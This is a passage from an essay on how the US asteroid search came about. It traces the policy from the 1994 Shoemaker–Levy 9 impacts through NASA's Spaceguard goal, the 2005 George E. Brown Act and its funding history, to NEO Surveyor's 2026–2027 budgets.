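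The review adds that impacts 100,000 times less energetic than the comet happen on Earth every year. That seems far too frequent, since a hundred-thousandth of the comet's energy is 3 to 5 megatons. Christopher Chyba, of the White House science office, estimated that an airburst like the 12-megaton explosion over Siberia in 1908 happens about once in 300 years. In that explosion, an object about 60 m across blew up some 10 km above the ground and flattened trees over 2,200 km². He said a blast that strong would also destroy wooden houses.

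Researchers had less success when they extended models of fireballs on Earth to Jupiter. In one such model, a 1 km fragment exploded 72 km above the 1-bar level, but Galileo's observations indicated that the fragments went deeper. The modeled fragment was about a billion times as massive as the objects the model was designed for.

### Whether the danger deserved public money

Mark Sykes joked that cars, planes and Spam were bigger worries than impacts. In their *Nature* article, Chapman and Morrison put an American's lifetime chance of dying in a motor accident at 1 in 100, in a plane crash at 1 in 20,000, from an impact also at 1 in 20,000, and from botulism at 1 in 3 million. On these figures, Sykes was right about cars, but planes were no more dangerous than impacts and tinned food was much less dangerous. The impact estimate was very uncertain, with limits of 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 250,000.

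Morrison told a scientific symposium that impacts, unlike other natural hazards, can "kill billions of people and endanger civilization", the Los Angeles Times reported. He also said an impact was the only natural hazard he could think of that people could avert.

A yearly risk of 1 in 2 million, applied to the 5.6 billion people alive in 1994, gives an average of 2,800 deaths a year. In almost every year nobody dies, so people who accept the same figures can still disagree about their importance. Gregory Canavan's figure of $60 million a year for detection and defence would come to about $21,000 for each death prevented, if the system stopped every large impact. With Chapman and Morrison's lowest estimate of the risk, the cost rises to about $270,000. The rarity of impacts is therefore a weak objection on its own to paying for protection, although the calculation assumes a defence that nobody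 had built.

Chapman thought impacts differed from plagues and world wars because they might leave no intact nation to help the others rebuild. But he ranked nuclear proliferation, genocide and pandemic disease as more important dangers, and he wrote that public money could reduce the harm from earthquakes and floods "much more effectively and certainly". His view is compatible with Morrison's claim, since people can limit the damage from an earthquake without being able to stop it, but it weakens the case for spending on asteroids first. Chyba, speaking for himself at the autumn meeting, said that other scientists wanted comparable sums for equally important global problems and that the government could not properly fund them all.

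## What Congress asked for and what NASA did, 1994 to 1998

While the fragments were hitting Jupiter, George Brown's House committee voted to give NASA ten years to catalogue the large comets and asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. The requirement almost certainly never became law. NASA drew up a plan anyway but did not fund it at the proposed level. In May 1998, it announced a similar goal of its own.

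### The amendment of July 1994

The committee made its request by adding a clause on asteroids to H.R. 4489, its latest NASA authorization bill, which Brown had introduced on 25 May 1994, almost two months before the first impact. The catalogue entry for the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *H.R. 4489--NASA Authorization Act, fiscal years 1995 and 1996* (1994) lists drafting sessions in two subcommittees on 12, 13 and 20 July. The last session fell midway through the impacts, and the committee added the clause that same week.

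The clause, which Morrison reproduces, directed NASA to "identify and catalogue within 10 years" the orbits of all comets and asteroids larger than 1 km that cross Earth's orbit. NASA was to work with the Department of Defense and the space agencies of other countries. The committee, which had asked only for studies in 1990, now wanted the search itself done in less than half the 25 years that the Spaceguard members had estimated it would take with six new telescopes.

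The clause opened with the words "To the extent practicable". NASA could not have complied without them, because most comets with long orbits would stay out of sight during any ten-year search. NASA could also use the phrase as an excuse if it missed many of the asteroids.

According to a NASA announcement the following month, the agency's administrator also had a much earlier deadline, 1 February 1995, to send Congress a plan with estimated budgets for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. The clause was part of an authorization, so it provided no money.

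### What became of the bill

The committee filed its report on the bill, House Report 103-654, on 3 August, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Legislative Reports* (1994). The House debated the bill on 8 August. The same day, the White House offered to support it if the House deleted a section on the space station (Clinton, 1994, *Statement of Administration Policy*). That section would have made NASA pay the costs of ending station contracts, which the White House budget office expected to add $750 million to the 1995 deficit. The administration also wanted changes to the parts on Russia and on satellite images of land. The statement did not mention asteroids, so the administration either had no objection to the asteroid clause or thought it too minor to name.

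The bill then went to the Senate, where the commerce committee reported it on 28 September. Senators debated it and proposed amendments on 5 October, according to the *Space Policy* entry in the Congressional Record's index. If the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, one must accept the other's text or both must appoint negotiators, called conferees, to agree on a common one. The index lists conferees for a bill on satellite television, but no conferees or conference report for H.R. 4489. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and this Congress ended that winter.

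Later bills also suggest that H.R. 4489 failed. The committee's 1993 NASA bill covered fiscal years 1994 and 1995, and H.R. 4489 covered 1995 and 1996. In 1995 the Senate passed another bill for 1996, the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1996*. The second and third bills each included a year that the previous one had covered, which would make sense if the earlier bills had not become law. Morrison, too, describes the asteroid clause only as an amendment to the House version.

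NASA received its money without the authorization bill. Its appropriation for fiscal 1995 was $14.377 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Congress Acts on Final NASA FY95 Funding Bill* (1994). President Clinton signed it on 28 September, according to *Calendars of the United States House of Representatives and History of Legislation* (1995). When the Senate debated the authorization bill a week later, NASA already had its budget, so neither the agency nor its supporters had an urgent reason to rescue the bill.

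### Shoemaker's plan

In August 1994, without waiting to see whether the bill would pass, NASA appointed a committee to write the plan and chose Eugene Shoemaker as chairman. In its announcement NASA described this as a response to "Congressional direction", which gave the impression that Congress had already ordered a search, although at most one chamber had approved the clause.

NASA announced eight members, but the final report lists eleven. The eleven included two members of the Russian Academy of Sciences, one official from the European Space Agency and one from the US Air Force Space Command. Morrison and Canavan, who had been on opposite sides of the quarrel over small asteroids, both joined. Canavan took no part in recommending funding for particular institutions.

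NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* ends with a note dated 30 June 1995, five months after the deadline. The workgroup's members wrote that they had worked under severe time restrictions, had not considered telescopes in space, and had not fully dealt with comets on long orbits. They traced their assignment to the House hearing of March 1993 and to public interest in Shoemaker–Levy 9.

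They kept the 1992 estimate of about 2,000 large objects, of which astronomers had by then found about 7%. They put the chance that one of the others would hit Earth during an average American's lifetime at about 1 in 1,000. This was somewhat high. With Shoemaker's 1990 figure for the average Earth-crossing asteroid and a lifetime of 75 years, the chance is

4.2 × 10^-9 × 1,860 × 75 ≈ 5.9 × 10^-4

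or about 1 in 1,700.

Better electronic detectors had made the search much cheaper than in 1992. Astronomers were replacing photographic plates with charge-coupled devices (CCDs), chips that turn light into an electrical signal. The Air Force had paid to develop large CCDs that recorded nearly all the light reaching them and delivered their images quickly. A smaller telescope with such a detector could find the same faint asteroid, and astronomers could use existing telescopes for much of the work.

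Alan Harris of JPL, a member of the group, simulated searches with three telescope systems. He generated 1,000 imaginary objects with realistic orbits. For each of 125 lunar months, about ten years in all, he calculated every object's position, speed across the sky and apparent brightness. He then counted the objects each system would detect. A telescope can cover a small area with long exposures, which show fainter objects, or a large area with short ones. Harris found it best to cover the whole accessible sky every month. Each of the three systems, including one with a telescope of only 0.6 m, could then detect about 80% or more of the objects.

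These results were optimistic because Harris assumed that engineers would fit the best available detectors and did not require a telescope to observe an object often enough to determine its orbit. He acknowledged that reaching 80% in practice might take two or more telescopes.

The group recommended two telescopes of about 2 m that would do nothing but search. The University of Arizona's Spacewatch team was already building one of them. One or two existing telescopes of about 1 m would help with the search and with measuring orbits, and a larger telescope would spend half its time studying what the objects were like. The group also wanted to expand the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid positions and computes orbits, because it expected the number of observations to rise a hundredfold. The yearly budgets add up as follows:

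| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Developing and operating the search | $6.5 million |
| New 2 m telescope | $6.4 million |
| Detectors and other search equipment | $5.4 million |
| Studies of the objects' physical properties | $3.8 million |
| Data centres | $1.9 million |
| Total | $24.0 million |

The average of $4.8 million a year was about one three-thousandth of NASA's budget. It did not include any costs to the Air Force.

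Even with this money, the group expected to find only 60–70% of the large asteroids and short-period comets by the end of 2006 and more than 90% five years later, short of the complete catalogue that Brown's committee wanted. With help from the Air Force and other countries, it thought it might reach 90% by 2006.

NASA was then spending about $1 million a year on searches. The group expected that, at this level, astronomers would know about 25% of the large objects after ten years and 90% around the middle of the next century. The second date looks too early, because discoveries slow down as fewer objects remain. In the first decade the unknown share would fall from 93% to 75%. If astronomers found the same proportion of the remaining objects in every later decade, the unknown share after n decades would be

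93% × (75/93)^n

This reaches 10% only after about 104 years. Harris likewise wrote that the existing photographic searches would take more than a century.

### NASA's reply and the new telescopes

NASA sent the plan to Congress in 1995 with a cover letter. Morrison (2000) wrote in his e-mail newsletter, *NEO News*, that in this letter NASA "effectively rejected" the plan's recommendations. Morrison had been a member of the group, but he was writing from memory five years later and did not quote the letter. His account does not make clear whether NASA objected to the goal, to the cost or to building a new telescope.

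NASA's spending supports his recollection. The group had asked for $4.3 million for the first year. In 1998 NASA told Congress that it had just doubled the search budget to $3 million, so it had been spending about $1.5 million. That was more than in 1995 but about a third of what the group had asked for.

Searches still improved, largely because astronomers adapted existing telescopes. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, describes the main examples. In 1995 NASA and the Air Force started Near-Earth Asteroid Tracking (NEAT), which used a 1 m Air Force telescope in Hawaii. The telescope belonged to a satellite-tracking network, one of the three systems Harris had simulated. The Lowell Observatory in Arizona had expected to begin its own search in 1995 with the 0.6 m telescope from the simulation, but did not start observing until 1998.

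Two more searches began in 1998. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory ran Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Research (LINEAR) with 1 m telescopes in New Mexico. The Catalina Sky Survey started in Arizona in April. NASA could therefore promise that year to search much faster without paying for the second 2 m telescope.

### The alarm over asteroid 1997 XF11

On 6 December 1997 James Scotti, who had confirmed the discovery of Shoemaker–Levy 9, found 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile (1.6 km) wide. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who had announced the comet's coming collision with Jupiter five years earlier, announced that the asteroid would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. He called it "virtually certain" to come within 80% of the Moon's distance and said there was a small chance it would hit Earth, according to a critique by Clark Chapman (Southwest Research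 Institute, 1998).

Chodas and Yeomans (1998) recalled in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?* that the first orbit calculations put the asteroid's closest approach at less than a quarter of the Moon's distance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Close Encounters Of the Asteroid Kind* reported that the asteroid might pass within 30,000 miles (about 48,000 km) of Earth or come no nearer than the Moon. The range was wide because astronomers had observed the asteroid for only three months and were predicting its position 30 years ahead.

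The alarm lasted about a day. Overnight, Eleanor Helin and Ken Lawrence of JPL found the asteroid in photographs they had taken at Palomar in 1990, according to the National Association of Science Writers' *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*. Those images extended the record from three months to eight years, and astronomers used it to calculate that the asteroid would miss Earth by almost 1 million km, more than twice the distance to the Moon.

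Astronomers argued for months about whether Marsden should have raised the possibility of a collision. In JPL's *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028*, Yeomans and Chodas said that they had put the probability of an impact at zero even before they had the 1990 images. Chapman argued that Marsden had frightened people even though the available data already showed the risk to be far below 1 in 10,000, the chance of an undiscovered asteroid of that size hitting Earth before 2028.

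Marsden admitted that he had chosen his words badly but defended the announcement. In *1997 XF11* (1999), the text of a talk to British astronomers, he said that the case had needed more observations and that almost everyone had ignored it. His centre had published the asteroid's calculated positions for 1990, which was why Helin and Lawrence found the images so quickly.

His defence holds for the notice to astronomers but is weaker for the statement to reporters. Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)* explains that Marsden's circular to astronomers was routine, but the press release virtually guaranteed headlines around the world. Astronomers could have searched the old photographs without the press release. Chapman wrote in a case study for the Southwest Research Institute (1999) that the press came away with less faith in astronomers. He also thought that mistaken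 predictions like this one might worry policymakers more than actual impacts would.

### Documentaries, films and the order of events

Morrison remembered several television documentaries about impacts at about the time of the alarm, including one by National Geographic. Hollywood films about a comet (*Deep Impact*) and an asteroid (*Armageddon*) were also due out. A press release of 13 March, reposted on the *Asteroid 1997 XF11 home page* (1998), calls both films "upcoming" and credits them and the alarm with reviving interest in asteroids. *Deep Impact* opened in the United States on 8 May. *Armageddon* opened on 1 July, too late to be part of the background to NASA's decision, though people sometimes include it with the alarm and *Deep Impact*.

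| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | NASA and the Air Force start NEAT; NASA sends Shoemaker's plan to Congress |
| 6 December 1997 | Scotti discovers 1997 XF11 |
| 11 March 1998 | Marsden announces a possible collision in 2028 |
| 12 March 1998 | JPL rules out the collision |
| April 1998 | The Catalina Sky Survey begins |
| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA commits itself to the 90% goal at a House hearing |
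| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |

*Armageddon* could have influenced NASA before the hearing only through its advance publicity. NASA announced at the hearing that it was doubling the search budget, so it must have made the decision earlier, but neither its testimony nor Morrison's recollections give a date. Morrison also remembered a meeting in Houston between asteroid researchers and two NASA officials, Tom Morgan and Carl Pilcher, and a series of high-level talks between NASA and the Air Force. He placed all of this in 1998 but was unsure of the order, so NASA may have decided on the increase before or after the alarm.

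### The hearing of May 1998

By 1998 the Republicans controlled the House, and Dana Rohrabacher of California chaired the space subcommittee. On 21 May it held a hearing called "Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities". Rohrabacher began by praising Brown, now in the minority, for his long efforts to make the government act. *Asteroids* (1998), NASA's summary of the hearing, records that he then criticised the agency for not "walking the talk". He complained that NASA could find $50 million for a project the vice president favoured, to transmit pictures of Earth into people's homes, but not the few million dollars a year that Shoemaker's group had recommended.

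Pilcher, who testified for NASA, replied that the agency had doubled the search budget to $3 million and would spend at least that much in future. He conceded that the previous budget had been too small to meet the goal in NASA's strategic plan of cataloguing 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km. He said NASA was following all of the Shoemaker group's recommendations except the one to build a dedicated 2 m telescope, because planned upgrades to existing telescopes could do the same work.

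Without the new telescope, the group's plan would have cost $17.6 million over five years, or about $3.5 million a year. NASA's $3 million was 15% less than that. Morrison later remembered the new budget as about $3.5 million, which would have matched the reduced plan almost exactly. Pilcher's description was therefore roughly right about the money by 1998, but NASA had taken three years to reach that level of funding.

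Canavan told the subcommittee that the search budget was still between a third and a half too low. If so, an adequate budget would have been $4.5–6 million a year, close to the $4.3–6.2 million in the original plan. He also warned that comets on long orbits might make up as much as half the danger and that nobody had a clear idea how to find them.

Chapman supported the 90% goal and, according to NASA's summary, attributed it to Shoemaker's report. But Shoemaker's group had promised to reach 90% within ten years only if the Air Force and other countries helped. Chapman also showed the members a chart comparing the risk of dying in an impact with other risks.

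Several members asked what the government would do if astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth. The witnesses replied that federal agencies had hardly discussed it. Ralph Hall, who had warned of tight science budgets four years earlier, asked whether anyone would take the subject seriously before a calamity happened. He said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and he and Rohrabacher told each witness to write a two-page plan.

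Pilcher concluded his testimony, reproduced in *NEO News*, by committing NASA to finding and cataloguing 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years. NASA's summary also mentions a period of five to six years, attributed to the strategic plan, but later NASA documents use ten years. Pilcher expected the necessary telescopes and partnerships, particularly with the Air Force, to be in place within one or two years.

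Pilcher also announced that NASA was setting up a Near-Earth Object Program Office, which it placed at JPL. The office would coordinate observations, make sure published orbits used the best data and organise public notice of any dangerous object. The confusion over 1997 XF11 had made this last task more urgent. The same year, the National Academies' *Exploration of Near Earth Objects* (1998) recommended that NASA coordinate the searches it was already funding and develop a policy for telling the public about possible hazards.

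### Who set the Spaceguard goal

The aim of finding 90% of near-Earth objects larger than 1 km within ten years became known as the Spaceguard goal. Later accounts differ on who set it. In his 1999 obituary of Brown, Morrison wrote that the House committee had asked NASA in 1994 for a plan to find 90% of the objects within a decade. Landis and colleagues wrote that Congress directed NASA in 1998 to meet the goal. Pilcher presented it as NASA's own commitment.

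Pilcher's account is the most accurate. In 1994 the House committee called for a ten-year search, but its clause covered all the objects and almost certainly lapsed with the bill. In 1998 a House subcommittee pressed NASA, but the hearing summary records no vote and no instruction except the one for the two-page plans. Landis and colleagues may have mistaken NASA's promise to Congress for an order from Congress.

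| | House committee, 1994 | Shoemaker's group, 1995 | NASA, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects larger than 1 km | Comets and asteroids that cross Earth's orbit | Mainly Earth-crossing asteroids and short-period comets | Near-Earth objects |
| Share to find in about ten years | All, "to the extent practicable" | 60–70%, or 90% with outside help | 90% |
| Money | Asked NASA for an estimate | $24 million over five years | At least $3 million a year |
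| Status | Part of a bill that almost certainly lapsed | Advice to NASA | NASA's own commitment |

Morrison traces the goal's ten-year period to the committee's vote in the week of the impacts. As for the 90%, he explains that he and his colleagues interpreted a complete survey as one that finds that share of the objects, because no survey finds everything. The 1992 report had already used a similar figure, and Shoemaker's group treated 90% as the standard for completeness.

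Since no law fixed the date, astronomers could not agree on when the ten years had begun. In the summer of 2000, Harris asked when they had started and suggested 1997 or 1998. Morrison had just given the deadline as 2009, but after reviewing Pilcher's testimony he changed it to the beginning of 2008. By 2003, a NASA study team was using the end of 2008 as the deadline.

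## The asteroid search after 1998 and what drove its funding

### Reaching the Spaceguard goal

By the end of June 2000, two years after NASA committed to the Spaceguard goal, astronomers had found 410 near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 km. Morrison told readers of his newsletter that the survey was about half complete, based on a recent estimate of 900 such asteroids and a target of finding 810. LINEAR, the Lincoln Laboratory search in New Mexico, had made 41 of the 53 discoveries in the first half of that year.

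Alan Harris, who had simulated the searches for Shoemaker's group, replied that finding half the objects did not mean half the work was done. A year earlier about 550 of the 900 had been unknown, and astronomers had since found 90 of them. If they continued to find the same proportion of the remainder each year, he calculated, they would reach 90% of the total in 2015. He expected the number of unknown objects to fall even more slowly than that. Larger telescopes might help, but he thought building them would take longer than waiting for LINEAR to finish.

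Harris made an arithmetical slip. He divided 550 by 90 to find how long the unknown number would take to fall to 37% of its starting value, and wrote 8 years, but the answer is 6.1. The time needed for the unknown number to fall from 550 to 90 is then

6.1 × ln(550/90) ≈ 11 years

That gives a date of 2010, counting from mid-1999. Landis and colleagues report that astronomers reached the goal at the end of 2010. The agreement is partly luck, because the searches improved and estimates of the total changed in the meantime.

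NASA had been more hopeful than Harris. The House Science Committee's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) reports that Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, told a House subcommittee in October 2002 that searchers had found more than 600 of about 1,000 large asteroids and would probably reach 90% by 2008. They reached 90% two or three years late, depending on when the ten-year deadline is counted from.

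### How astronomers estimate what is missing

Nobody can count undiscovered asteroids, but astronomers can estimate their number from how often a search finds objects that are already in the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue holds 410 large asteroids, and a telescope scans the sky without using it. The telescope detects 100 large asteroids, of which 46 turn out to be known. If known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to detect, the catalogue contains about 46% of them all, and the total is

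410 × 100/46 ≈ 890

Chance alone could easily have made the number of known objects 41 or 51 instead of 46, which would put the total at 1,000 or 800.

The method usually makes a catalogue look more complete than it is. Some asteroids often pass near Earth in a dark sky, so they are likely to be in both the catalogue and the new sample. Others stay near the Sun in the sky or rarely come close to Earth, and are missing from both. Astronomers correct for this with simulations like Harris's.

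Size is another source of error. Most telescopes measure reflected sunlight, so a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. Astronomers use the absolute magnitude H, a measure of brightness at a standard distance on which lower numbers are brighter. An asteroid that reflects a fraction p of the light falling on it has a diameter in kilometres of about

(1,329/√p) × 10^(−H/5)

Morrison counted every asteroid brighter than H = 18 as larger than 1 km. An asteroid with H = 18 is 1 km across if it reflects 11% of the sunlight that hits it, but 1.7 km across if it reflects only 4% and less than 0.7 km across if it reflects 25%.

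### The George E. Brown Act of 2005

At the 2002 hearing, Morrison called for a search for smaller asteroids that could still kill millions of people. Weiler thought this premature and said NASA should stay out of any such ground-based search because it was mainly a space-mission agency. Joseph Burns, an astronomer at Cornell University, disagreed. He presented a National Research Council recommendation that NASA and the National Science Foundation share the cost of a large survey telescope able to find 90% of near-Earth objects down to 300 m. The successor to that proposed telescope is the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile.

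In 2003 a study team appointed by NASA recommended extending the search to objects as small as 140 m. Dana Rohrabacher, who had chaired the 1998 hearing, introduced a bill in June 2004 and again in March 2005. He named it after George Brown, who had died in 1999. The version the House Science Committee approved in May 2005 covered objects 100 m and larger and authorized $20 million for each of the next two fiscal years. In its report, the committee cited recent press accounts of asteroids passing close to Earth.

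Congress enacted a revised version in December 2005 as part of a NASA authorization act. In the U.S. Code, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey* directs NASA to find, track and catalogue near-Earth objects at least 140 m across, with the goal of completing 90% of the catalogue within 15 years. Its findings mention the extinction of the dinosaurs and objects discovered only days before their closest approach, but not the collision with Jupiter.

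Unlike the clause of July 1994, this one became law, but it specified no amount of funding. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, calls this omission the law's major flaw. For the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, which was less than its headquarters staff spent on travel.

NASA missed the deadline at the end of 2020. Amy Mainzer, an astronomer at the University of California, Los Angeles, later told Congress that the telescopes had not been sensitive enough, according to the Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee* (2025). The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* attributes the missed deadline to a lack of funding. The two explanations are compatible, because more sensitive telescopes cost more. An asteroid 140 m across has about a fiftieth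 of the surface area of one 1 km across, so it reflects about a fiftieth of the light. A telescope on Earth that can detect the larger asteroid at a given distance can detect the smaller one only when it is roughly seven times closer. There are also about 25 times as many objects to find.

The House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a briefing for a hearing, gives these estimates of how complete the catalogue is:

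| Diameter | Estimated number of near-Earth objects | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 km | up to 1,000 | about 95% |
| More than 140 m | up to 25,000 | about 44% by late 2024 |
| More than 50 m | more than 230,000 | under 8% |
| Less than 50 m | tens of millions | under 1% |

When astronomers had found 44% of the estimated total of objects larger than 140 m, or about 11,000, they needed another 11,500 to reach 90%. In 2026 Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* still put the share at under half. Earlier percentages are hard to compare because estimates of the total differ. For example, Dreier gives 40% for January 2019, while the House committee cites only a third for 2021.

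### NASA's spending from 1998 to 2026

NASA's search budget barely changed in the ten years after the 1998 hearing. It then rose in several steps, and from 2016 it included money for spacecraft. Dreier compiled the figures for 2008 to 2019. The latest figures come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) and Kiraly's *You just saved NASA's budget* (2026). A US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

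| Fiscal year | Search and planetary defence, in millions of dollars | Developments |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | about 3 | NASA doubles the search budget |
| 2009 | 3.7 | A White House panel suggests sending astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2010 | 5.8 | The National Research Council reports on the search |
| 2011 | 7.8 | The White House had requested 20.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | The larger budget takes effect |
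| 2013 | 20.5 | An asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk in February |
| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA plans to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2015 | 40 | First budget request drawn up after Chelyabinsk |
| 2017 | 60 | Includes 16.1 for a test of asteroid deflection |
| 2019 | 157 | Includes 98 for the deflection test |
| 2022 | about 150 | The deflection test succeeds |
| 2024 | 296.7 | Includes 255.7 for the NEO Surveyor telescope |
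| 2026 | at least 300 | Congress provides 300 for NEO Surveyor alone |

The 2026 total was about $338 million, more than 100 times the 1998 budget, if the rest of the programme received what the White House had requested for it. But almost all the growth since 2014 has gone to spacecraft. Without NEO Surveyor, NASA's planetary defence budget for 2024 was $41 million, about the same as ten years earlier and worth less after inflation. The money outside NEO Surveyor pays for most of the ground-based telescopes.

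### Astronauts, Chelyabinsk and a spacecraft built in Maryland

Dreier attributes the increases first requested for 2011 and 2014 largely to plans for human spaceflight. In 2009 a committee appointed by President Obama judged that NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon was unsustainable. It proposed a more flexible series of destinations, including a near-Earth asteroid. A few months later the White House cancelled the Moon programme and asked for five times as much money for the asteroid search. In justifying the request, NASA described the asteroids as possible destinations and resources for exploration. Later in 2010 Obama directed NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

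NASA revised the plan in its budget request for 2014. Under the Asteroid Redirect Mission, a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts would study it. NASA gave the need to find a suitable asteroid as a reason for doubling the search budget. The mission never flew, but NASA kept the increased funding for the search. A review of the NASA history by Conway and colleagues likewise attributes the increase to the change in exploration policy rather than to any new recognition of the threat.

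In the budget documents, NASA itself ties the increases to astronauts, which supports this account. This does not prove that the danger to Earth was unimportant, because an agency may choose whatever argument it expects to work, and the 2011 request also cited the National Research Council's report, which had shown how a larger budget would improve the search. Dreier replies that the scientific case had hardly changed since 2005, so it cannot explain why the money arrived when it did.

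The best-known rival explanation for the funding is the explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in February 2013. An asteroid about 20 m across entered the atmosphere at roughly 18 km/s and exploded 23 km above the ground with an energy of 0.44 megatons. The blast broke windows over some 500 km², injured more than 1,600 people and caused about $33 million in damage. Nobody had detected the asteroid beforehand, partly because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

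*Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, a space policy news report, credits Chelyabinsk with having "galvanized interest" in the threat. Dreier doubts that the explosion caused the budget to double in 2014, because the White House had already settled its request when the asteroid arrived. Congress had not yet voted on that request, and the explosion could have made it more willing to approve the money, but it had also provided the full amounts requested for 2012 and 2013. The first request that officials drew up after the explosion was $40 million for 2015, slightly less than the year before. Chelyabinsk may have protected the larger budget or contributed to NASA's decision to open a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, but no increase in the search budget promptly followed it.

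The next large increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft designed to change an asteroid's orbit by crashing into it. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects that Congress wanted to support the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and had no other planetary mission as it finished a probe to the Sun. DART hit the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022 and altered its orbit around a larger asteroid.

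### The response to asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 the Minor Planet Center received the first reports of 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 53 and 67 m across. Astronomers soon found that it had about a 1% chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. By 18 February 2025 NASA had raised the probability to 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size. By the end of the month NASA had lowered it to 0.0004%.

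A probability often rises in this way before it collapses. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line 410,000 km long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of a hit is

12,700/410,000 ≈ 3.1%

If new observations halve the length of the line and Earth is still on it, the chance of impact doubles, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line has shortened so much that it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

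NASA was much better prepared for this case than it had been for 1997 XF11. By 2025 it had procedures for notifying other agencies and the United Nations, and it published revised probabilities as observations came in. It also coordinated an international network of observers that had been only a proposal two decades earlier.

The House space subcommittee discussed the asteroid at a hearing on 15 May 2025. Matthew Payne, the director of the Minor Planet Center, testified that his staff tracked 38,000 near-Earth objects and processed more than 50 million observations of solar system objects each year. Members of both parties supported the search but differed over the White House's plan to cut NASA's budget by 24% and its science budget by 47%. The senior Democrats warned that the cuts would deprive NASA of expertise it needed for planetary defence.

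### NEO Surveyor

NASA now relies mainly on one spacecraft, NEO Surveyor, to complete the catalogue that Congress ordered in 2005. Its 50 cm telescope will detect the heat asteroids give off, so it can find those that reflect little light. Heat also gives a better estimate of an asteroid's size than visible brightness does. The telescope will operate 1.5 million km from Earth in the direction of the Sun, behind a shade that will let it search parts of the sky that daylight hides from telescopes on the ground.

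NEO Surveyor struggled for years to get funding. Then called NEOCam, it lost a competition among planetary science missions that opened in 2015. NASA adopted it as a planetary defence mission in 2019, but the White House's budget request for 2023 cut its funding sharply and delayed its launch from 2026 by at least two years. A House committee then added $55 million, for a total of $94.9 million, according to the National Space Society's *The Urgently Needed NEO Surveyor Spacecraft to Detect Dangerous Asteroids*.

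Since then NEO Surveyor has fared better than most of NASA's science programme. The White House proposed cutting science by 47% in 2026 but still requested $266.3 million for the telescope. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million. The White House then proposed a 46% cut to science for 2027. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) counted 53 missions that would probably end under that proposal, which again kept funding for NEO Surveyor, along with other missions close to launch.

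In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with at least $283.7 million for the telescope, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The full House had not passed the bill by 12 November, when Senate appropriators released their own version (Smith 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Both committees rejected the White House's proposed overall cut to NASA, but Congress had not settled the budget for the fiscal year, which had begun six weeks earlier.

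NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor in September 2027 and has promised to do so by June 2028. In October, NASA (2026) announced progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component. The telescope's initial five-year survey should find at least two-thirds of near-Earth objects larger than 140 m. Mainzer expects it to take 10 to 12 years to reach 90%. If the telescope launches in 2027 and that period starts then, NASA would meet the 2005 goal between 2037 and 2039, almost two decades late.

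NASA's spending on planetary defence will probably fall long before then. In its 2025 budget plan the agency projected $346 million for 2027 but only $81 million for 2028, when it would no longer be building the telescope.

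## How much of the policy change was due to the comet

People who credit the comet with the asteroid search are claiming that without the collision, the search would have come later or not at all.

Sources differ on how much the impacts influenced policy. According to StarDate's *Moon and Jupiter* (2019), they "spurred Congress to require NASA" to start looking for dangerous objects. NASA wrote that year that Congress had given the order by 1998, with Hubble's pictures of Jupiter fresh in members' minds. Landis and colleagues, who include two NASA officials responsible for the search, credit the impacts with "significant impetus". Another NASA article calls them only "a factor". Scientific American's *The Comet That Battered Jupiter, and Shook Congress* describes the effect on policy as "indirect", despite its title. Space.com's *Shoemaker-Levy 9* places Congress's decision after the release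 of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*.

StarDate's version is wrong. The House had asked for studies in 1990, its July 1994 search clause almost certainly never became law, and NASA set the 1998 goal itself. The milder versions are harder to check because they don't specify whether the comet affected the House clause, the plan that Shoemaker's group wrote in 1995, NASA's 1998 commitment, or the money and telescopes. It probably did not affect all of these equally.

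### Theories of attention and policy

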